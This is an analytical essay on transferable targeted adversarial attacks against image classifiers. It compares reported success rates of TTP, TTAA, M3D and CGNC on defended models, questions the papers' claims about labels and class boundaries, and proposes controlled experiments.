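The reported results for TTP on adversarially trained models are hard to reconcile. Naseer and colleagues' TTP generators succeeded on 4.63% of images when both the surrogate and the adversarially trained model were ResNet-50s. In the TTAA paper, TTP reaches 45.71% on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a DenseNet-121 surrogate, which should be the harder case. The choice of target classes and the use of paintings can't explain a gap this large, since TTP's rates on ordinary models in the TTAA paper are unremarkable.

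The models themselves are the most likely cause. The TTAA paper calls them "adversarially trained" but gives no training method, budget, source or clean accuracy. They can't all come from Salman and colleagues, whose model lists include neither a VGG-19 nor a DenseNet-121.

A very small training budget would explain the results. Salman and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, and its clean accuracy of 75.68% is almost the same as that of their ordinary model. Such a network counts as adversarially trained but probably behaves like an undefended one. Alternatively, the training may have failed, a known problem with single-step attack methods, or the team may have loaded the wrong weights. Attacking the three models directly with PGD at a budget of 1 or 2 would show within minutes whether they are at all robust.

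Until someone does this, the table shows only that TTAA beats TTP on all six pairings, as it mostly did on ordinary models. It isn't evidence that either method evades adversarial training.

### The 2026 benchmark on five defences

Wang and colleagues included five defences in their benchmark of 1,000 images, with a budget of 16: adversarial training, NRP, DiffPure (a form of diffusion purification), randomised smoothing and HGD (High-level Representation Guided Denoiser). Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common label. HGD cleans the image with a network whose training loss compares the classifier's features or logits on cleaned and original images.

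| Defence | TTP | M3D | AIM | L2T (per image) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DiffPure | 1.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| NRP | 1.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| HGD | 57.8% | 80.2% | 30.3% | 86.8% |

M3D's large lead over TTP on ordinary models almost disappears against every defence except HGD. The generators can't be ranked on adversarial training or randomised smoothing, because 0.2% of 1,000 images is two images. Both rates are close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

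HGD provides almost no protection. TTP and M3D both do slightly better against it than against the undefended MobileNet-v2. HGD dates from 2018 and was trained to remove the perturbations of older attacks, so it may not remove the broad, class-like patterns that generators produce.

With adversarial training, TTP's 0.2% in this benchmark is close to the 0.56% that Naseer and colleagues reported. The benchmark's NRP results don't clearly contradict the TTP paper either, because NRP was the strongest of the cleaning methods there at a budget of 16. The benchmark didn't include TTAA, but its 0.2% for TTP is far below the 72.09% that Zhibo Wang's team measured.

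Wang and colleagues also give few details about the benchmark's defended models. For adversarial training, they cite *Fast is Better than Free*, a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, but state no training budget. Their description of the settings omits the noise level for randomised smoothing and the classifier used with each cleaning method. They don't list clean accuracies, though their untargeted tests allow a rough estimate. Even under the least effective untargeted attacks, the adversarially trained model misclassifies about 38% of the images, randomised smoothing 26% and DiffPure 8%. Most of those errors probably occur on clean images too, so adversarial training and smoothing seem to reduce clean accuracy considerably here.

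OPS, a per-image attack, seems to be an exception. Its targeted success rate is 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, 36.3% on randomised smoothing and 39.1% on DiffPure, while no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeds 0.4% on the first two or 2.9% on DiffPure. But OPS reaches only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and it would be strange for a defence to make a model easier to attack. Wang and colleagues may have counted every wrong label as a success for the defended models. That mistake would produce roughly the reported rates of 45.2% and 36.3%, which are only 7 to 10 points above the error rates under weak untargeted attacks. The figures are worth checking because, if they are correct, OPS is by far the best targeted attack on defended models.

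### One label for different models

Other papers use the same labels differently. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) tests the same five types of defence as Wang and colleagues, but for adversarial training it uses the "ensemble/adv-trained setting", an older type of model trained on attacks made on other networks. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compares generators on six models with a "robust training mechanism": two early adversarially trained Inception networks and four ResNet-50s trained with stylised or augmented images. A high average over those six would be little evidence of how well the generators attack models adversarially trained with a budget of 4 or 8.

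A useful report of results on a defended model gives the perturbation budget and norm used to train the model, its clean accuracy, and its accuracy under a direct attack. Naseer and colleagues provide the first two, while Zhibo Wang's team provides none.

### When either side adapts

In all of these tests the generator was trained without the defence, so the low rates may overestimate the protection. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studied cleaning methods, including JPEG and DiffPure, that each work well against ordinary PGD. Attack images optimised through one suitable cleaning method also transferred to the others. It would be simple to try this with TTP by placing a cleaning step between the generator and the surrogate during training. DiffPure would be slow because it runs a diffusion model on every image and TTP's training uses millions, but a faster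 cleaning method might work instead.

Defenders can adapt too, but the tests of TTP and M3D used general-purpose defences, so they may underestimate the protection that a defence adapted to these generators would give. A defender with a copy of a generator could produce any number of perturbed images, at one forward pass each, and fine-tune a classifier on them with the correct labels. A detector might be even easier to train, because each generator serves one target class, clipping leaves many pixel values exactly 16 away from the original, and other networks can often recognise the target class from the perturbation alone.

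No one seems to have published a test of a defence trained on images from TTP, TTAA or M3D. The closest work is probably *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), which proposes a defence against fixed patterns that each work on many images. Its results may not carry over, since the TTP, TTAA and M3D generators adapt the pattern to each image.

Such a defence would also have to work against generators it was not trained on, because an attacker can train a new one. A reasonable test would be to retrain HGD on images from TTP generators for five of the ten usual classes, then attack it with TTP generators for the other five and with M3D. If the success rates fell from 57.8% and 80.2% to near zero, HGD's poor results would be due to outdated training data. If HGD improved only against the five classes used in retraining, the defender would need to retrain it for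 every new target.

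## Whether the method avoids labels and class boundaries

Naseer and colleagues explain TTP's transfer by what its loss leaves out, namely labels and class boundaries. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Models place the boundaries between classes differently, so an attack that relies on one model's boundaries often fails on another.
2. Models share the features of a class, such as what a goose looks like.
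3. TTP's loss matches the target class's features and doesn't use boundaries.
4. TTP's perturbations therefore transfer.

The paper's conclusion depends on a mostly implicit claim that models share features, because features that only the surrogate computes would transfer no better than its class boundaries.

### Shared boundaries and shared features

Class boundaries probably differ less between models than the argument requires. Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that boundaries align well across ImageNet classifiers, and results in the TTP paper support this. GAP uses cross-entropy to the target label, the kind of loss that Naseer and colleagues blame for poor transfer, yet it succeeded on 71.72% of images when transferred from ResNet50 to DenseNet121. If the two models' boundaries had little in common, the rate would be close to zero.

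From VGG19-BN to DenseNet121, GAP succeeded on only 16.19% of images and TTP on 45.77%, whereas TTP reached 81.64% from ResNet50. VGG19-BN is therefore a poor surrogate for both methods, and avoiding class boundaries, if TTP does avoid them, only partly solves the problem of transfer between models.

The evidence on shared features is mixed. Nakka and Salzmann saw similar textures in the middle layers of different networks. *Breaking Dataset Boundaries* presents CD-MTA, a generator that receives a picture of the target class as a second input, so it can target classes that were absent from its training. CD-MTA transferred best to such classes when it was trained on the middle layers of a ResNet-50, which have a 14×14 grid of features. The later 7×7 layers and the 1,000 logits did worse, which the paper attributes to their being specific to one dataset and its classes. TTP's loss uses the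 logits, but the comparison isn't exact. A TTP generator only targets the class it trained on, so class-specific outputs are less of a problem.

The "snowmobile" patterns that TTP learned from two DenseNets are also evidence against shared features, because even networks from the same family seemed to rely on different parts of the picture.

### What the 1,000 outputs contain

In TTP's main experiments, the "features" are the surrogate's 1,000 class outputs, which describe only where an image lies relative to the surrogate's class boundaries.

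To see why, write h for the numbers that enter the surrogate's last layer. ResNet50 has 2,048 of them. The last layer computes each logit as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where w_k and b_k are learned weights for class k. The boundary between classes j and k is where their logits are equal:

(w_j − w_k) · h + b_j − b_k = 0

The softmax outputs satisfy

log(p_j / p_k) = z_j − z_k = (w_j − w_k) · h + b_j − b_k

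This is zero on the boundary and positive on class j's side, and its size is proportional to h's distance from the boundary. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 such boundaries. If a changed image has the same outputs as a goose photograph, it lies on the same side of every boundary as the photograph, and at the same distance.

The gradients lead to the same conclusion. Let g_k be the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k. For cross-entropy to the target label t,

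g_k = p_k − 1 if k = t, and g_k = p_k otherwise

For TTP's distribution-matching loss on one pair of images,

g_k = (p_k − q_k) + p_k [ log(p_k / q_k) − D(p‖q) ]

Both sets of derivatives add up to zero over the classes. The gradient that reaches h is therefore

Σ_k g_k w_k = Σ_k g_k (w_k − w_t)

Each difference w_k − w_t is perpendicular to the boundary between class k and the target class, so both losses move the surrogate's features along the same directions and differ only in how they weight those directions.

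There are at most 999 independent directions of this kind, so at least 1,049 of the 2,048 dimensions of h have no effect on the outputs. Suppose there are only two classes, with weights (2, 1) for goose and (1, 1) for swan. Raising the second feature by 5 adds 5 to both logits and leaves the softmax unchanged. If that feature measured how feathery the picture looks, TTP's distribution-matching loss would not reward matching it. (The neighbourhood-similarity loss uses raw logits, which adds at most one more direction.)

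Unlike cross-entropy, TTP's loss favours a particular position relative to all the classes, but this extra information is still about class boundaries. Zhibo Wang's team treats the same formula as the label part of TTAA and adds a separate loss for features.

### Where labels enter

The TTP paper describes its approach as "independent of the source or target domain labels", and Naseer and colleagues write on the method's code page that it doesn't rely on data annotations. This is true of the loss formula, which contains neither the target label nor the source image's label, but labels enter the training in other places. The table compares the main experiments with one that used MoCo, a network trained without labels.

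| Part of the training | Main experiments | MoCo experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss formula | No labels | No labels |
| Source images | No labels | No labels |
| Surrogate's weights | Learned from ImageNet labels | No labels |
| Outputs that the loss compares | One per ImageNet class | No labels |
| Target-class images | Chosen by ImageNet class | Chosen by ImageNet class |

Naseer and colleagues took the 1,300 target-class images from ImageNet "without their original labels", but choosing them required the labels, since someone had to know which photographs show geese, for example. An attacker could instead collect pictures from a web search, which would provide a rougher label.

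With an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, GAP needs less labelled data than TTP. To target "goose", it needs only the position of that class in the surrogate's list of classes, and no goose photographs. TTP has the advantage when the surrogate has no class outputs, because GAP's loss then has no target class output to use. The paper's claim that the attack can eliminate the cost of labelling therefore applies only to surrogates like MoCo, and even then someone has to select the target-class images.

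### The MoCo experiment

MoCo (momentum contrast) makes two randomly altered crops of each photograph and trains a network to give them similar features, while giving different photographs different features. Pictures of geese may end up with similar features because they look alike, but none of the network's outputs corresponds to the class "goose".

Naseer and colleagues trained TTP generators against MoCo features and ran the usual test with ten target classes, all source classes and a perturbation budget of 16. These generators transferred better than the GAP and CDA baselines, which need a classifier trained on labels. The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart, so the exact margin is hard to state.

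The MoCo result is the best evidence that TTP can work without class boundaries, because the surrogate had none. With an ordinary classifier, the target-class images mostly produce a soft label close to "goose", as the centroid derivation showed. A label couldn't replace the images with MoCo, where they are the generator's only source of information about the target.

The experiment doesn't show that avoiding class boundaries improves transfer. GAP and CDA lacked TTP's blur and augmented copies, so their lower scores may have nothing to do with boundaries. Success with MoCo also doesn't explain the main results, where the surrogate had class outputs and the loss used them.

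### Training on paintings

Naseer and colleagues also replaced the source photographs with paintings, while the surrogate and the target-class images still came from ImageNet. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the generators trained on paintings did better, at 84.76% to 81.64%. That pairing is unusual, though. Photographs did better in 10 of the 12 pairings of surrogate and unseen model, as these averages over four unseen models reflect:

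| Surrogate | Paintings | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 36.5% | 37.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| ResNet50 | 77.5% | 79.7% |

The differences are small, so TTP needs neither labels for its source images nor source images that resemble the test photographs. Weng and colleagues' cross-entropy generators also transferred about equally well whichever of two photograph collections they were trained on, so this isn't specific to TTP's loss. The paintings result therefore supports the claim about source labels, but it can't support the claim about class boundaries.

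### The data-leakage objection

According to *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, a method involves data leakage if its surrogate was trained on the same dataset as the unseen model, even when the source images come from another domain. The paper gives TTP as an example.

TTP's tests have two such leaks. The surrogate learned from the same photographs and labels as the unseen models, and the target-class images come from that same training set. (The paper says that TTP uses all the images of the unknown dataset to learn the target distribution. The surrogate has trained on all of them, but the generator's own training uses only 1,300 target-class images.)

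The team tested attacks without this overlap by training generators on ImageNet and attacking classifiers of bird species, aircraft and cars. One of the generators was CGNC, which receives the target class as text. The ranges cover three surrogates and three classifiers per dataset.

| Dataset | Random guessing | CGNC | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9–12.8% |
| 100 aircraft types | 1.0% | 1.7–1.8% | 5.3–21.1% |
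| 196 car models | 0.5% | 0.6% | 4.8–18.7% |

CGNC did little better than guessing, but this doesn't show that TTP would fail too, because CGNC had to target classes missing from its training, which a TTP generator never does. The team left TTP out of the comparison for that reason. A fair test would train TTP with an ImageNet surrogate and photographs of one car model as the target-class images, then attack the car classifier. TTP's loss allows this because it needs only pictures of the target, whereas GAP's loss needs a class the surrogate was trained to recognize. This could be an advantage of matching images rather than a label, but nobody seems to have measured it.

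Naseer and colleagues could reply that their main tests never assume the training data is secret. They define three situations, one each for an attacker who doesn't know the unseen model's architecture, its decision space, or its defence. In the first, the attacker has a surrogate trained on labelled data, so sharing ImageNet is part of the set-up, not a mistake. It is also realistic for the many systems built on public ImageNet weights.

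The reply is weaker for the MoCo experiment, which represents the "unknown decision space". MoCo's public weights were trained on ImageNet photographs, so the surrogate probably learned from the same images as the unseen models, though without the labels. The target-class images also leak some information in this experiment.

The objection also makes the high ImageNet scores weaker evidence of success on other systems. On Google Cloud Vision, which has its own labels, TTP's success rate was close to zero for three of the five target classes. M3D did much better on those classes with an ImageNet surrogate, so targeted transfer doesn't depend entirely on a shared list of labels.

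One could measure how much TTP benefits from shared training photographs by splitting ImageNet's training set in half. The surrogate would train on one half, and two unseen models with identical architectures would train on different halves. If TTP did much better on the model trained on the surrogate's half, shared photographs would matter. If the two success rates were close, any remaining advantage would have to come from shared classes or the same kind of photographs.

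### Cross-entropy in TTP's set-up

If relying on class boundaries is what limits transfer, cross-entropy should do much worse than TTP's loss even with the same generator, blur and training images. Anqi Zhao's team came close to testing this in the M3D ablation, in a run with one fixed ResNet50 as the surrogate. The table compares that run with the GAP and TTP results from Naseer and colleagues.

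| Unseen model | GAP | M3D with one fixed surrogate | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19-BN | 58.47% | 71.26% | 78.15% |
| DenseNet121 | 71.72% | 81.73% | 81.64% |
| ResNet152 | 64.89% | 78.36% | 80.56% |
| WRN-50-2 | 61.82% | 78.88% | 78.25% |
| **Average, ordinary models** | **64.2%** | **77.6%** | **79.7%** |
| Stylised ResNet50 | 12.96% | 24.18% | 30.17% |

The M3D paper doesn't write out the loss for this run, but with one fixed surrogate, the only term left is cross-entropy to the target label. The generator, blur and clipping match TTP's, and the number of source images is almost the same. The learning rate was 0.0002, compared with 0.0001 in the TTP paper. M3D as a whole uses TTP's augmentations, so this run probably did too, though the ablation section doesn't specify the augmentations or the number of epochs.

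On the ordinary models, the M3D run is 13.3 points better than GAP and only 2.1 points worse than TTP. GAP also uses the target label, so most of TTP's lead over GAP seems to come from the rest of its training rather than from matching images. On the stylised model, the run is 11.2 points better than GAP and 6.0 points worse than TTP.

The remaining gap varies by model. TTP leads by 6.9 points on VGG19-BN and 6.0 on the stylised model, but the methods are practically tied on DenseNet121 and WRN-50-2. This roughly fits the feature explanation, since a loss that captures more of the target class should help most on models that differ from the surrogate. It could also be noise, since TTP's own results varied by a similar amount between papers.

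The TTP paper's ablation seems to conflict with this, because the distribution-matching loss alone achieved more than twice the transfer of GAP and CDA to a stylised VGG16. But Naseer and colleagues ran the baselines with default settings or the original authors' code, so the loss may not have been the only difference. The gain was probably at most about 9 points. Both experiments would fit a benefit of that size on stylised models and almost none on similar ordinary ones.

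### CGNC and masked fine-tuning

*CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* introduced CGNC in 2024 as a single generator for many target classes. Its input includes a sentence such as "a photo of a goose", converted into a list of numbers by CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The generator's training loss is cross-entropy to the target label.

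CGNC specialises its generator in one class by fixing the sentence and training for five more epochs with the same loss. During this training, a random mask removes patches of the perturbation at a mask ratio of 0.2, similar to TTAA's random perturbation dropping. This produces a separate generator for each class, as with TTP.

In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also trained with cross-entropy, but used a diffusion model to change the image in several steps. The table gives average success on six unseen models for eight target classes.

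| Attack | Training loss | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Cross-entropy | 36.2% | 35.1% |
| TTP | TTP's three losses | 31.1% | 60.1% |
| Pattern injection | TTP's three losses | 52.8% | 65.4% |
| CGNC, one generator for eight classes | Cross-entropy | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned without the mask | Cross-entropy | 60.5% | 62.4% |
| CGNC, fine-tuned with the mask | Cross-entropy | 70.0% | 68.8% |
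| Dual-Flow, fine-tuned | Cross-entropy | **76.8%** | **73.2%** |

(The *Dual-Flow* paper prints 76.12% for its last result, but that average includes the surrogate. Without it, the average is 73.2%.)

TTP beats GAP by 25 points when ResNet-152 is the surrogate, but with Inception-v3, GAP leads by 5 points and does better on four of the six unseen models. Dependence on class boundaries can't explain this reversal, since GAP relies on the label with both surrogates. Chen and colleagues report the same baseline figures as the CGNC paper, so their table doesn't independently confirm the reversal.

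CGNC with masked fine-tuning beats TTP by 39 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and by 9 with ResNet-152. On a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it reached 33.3%, compared with 24.6% for TTP and 7.3% for GAP. A generator trained with cross-entropy can therefore transfer well even to the kind of model on which TTP's loss seemed to help most.

These results don't show that cross-entropy is the better loss, because CGNC differs from TTP in several other ways:

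- **The mask.** It accounts for 9.5 of the 17.2 points that fine-tuning adds with Inception-v3, and 6.5 of the 10.4 points with ResNet-152. Without it, CGNC is only 2.2 points ahead of TTP on ResNet-152. TTP might benefit from a mask too.
- **Training data.** CGNC uses the whole ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images, and TTP's original training used 50,000. When the CGNC team used a quarter of the set, the average for the eight-class generator with ResNet-152 fell from 58.4% to 37.9%. The team writes that TTP and the other generators also use the full set, which contradicts the TTP paper, so the amount of data behind TTP's figures in this comparison is uncertain.
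- **Text from CLIP.** Replacing the sentences with plain class labels lowered the eight-class generator's success by about 11 points on four unseen models. After fine-tuning for one class the sentence never changes, so it can help only through what the generator learned earlier.
- **Training on many classes first.** The generator learns eight classes for ten epochs before it specialises. No run starts from random weights with a single class.

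Dual-Flow has an even larger head start because it builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures.

The CGNC paper attributes CGNC's success to capturing the target class's features, and says that earlier many-class generators learn only the surrogate's classification boundary. Naseer and colleagues explain TTP's success in much the same way. But CGNC trains with cross-entropy to a label, so the same explanation has been given for two opposite choices of loss. The CGNC paper also states that TTP can't work when the source images include none of the target class. The paintings experiment contradicts this. TTP doesn't need the target class among its source images because it takes its target-class images from a separate collection.

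### An experiment to isolate the loss

A controlled comparison would keep the surrogate, generator, source images, blur, clipping and augmented copies the same and change only the loss. It would leave out the neighbourhood-similarity loss, which has no counterpart in cross-entropy. Four versions would be enough with ResNet50 as the surrogate:

- cross-entropy to the target label;
- TTP's distribution-matching loss with real target-class images;
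- the same loss with the two average outputs, a and g, in place of those images;
- the same loss on the 2,048 features before the last layer, so that the surrogate's class boundaries play no part.

The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each loss, on models that aren't in the final test. The test should include a VGG, a vision transformer and a stylised model, because existing results suggest that any benefit is largest on models unlike the surrogate.

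If real images and their averages give the same transfer, and both do better than the label, the benefit comes from the soft label. If matching the 2,048 features is the only version that improves on the label, features matter but TTP's usual loss doesn't capture them. If all four versions perform equally well, TTP's lead over GAP comes from the rest of its training.

An even more direct test of the boundary argument would be to freeze a MoCo network and train a single layer on top of it to predict ImageNet labels, which adds class boundaries without changing the features. One set of generators would train with cross-entropy through the new layer, and another would train to match the MoCo features directly. If Naseer and colleagues are right, perturbations from the second set should transfer clearly better.

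Ten target classes would probably be too few to detect a 2-point difference between losses. When Naseer and colleagues added augmentation, the gains on VGG16 had a standard deviation of about 16 points across classes. If changing the loss has equally uneven effects, the standard error of the average difference would be about 5 points with ten classes and about 1.6 points with 100.

Full training for 100 classes and four losses would take 400 runs of 20 epochs. One epoch per run may be enough for a first look, since TTP beat fully trained GAP and CDA generators after a single epoch. This would take about as much compute as 20 full runs. A smaller set of full-length runs could then show whether the ranking changes with longer training.
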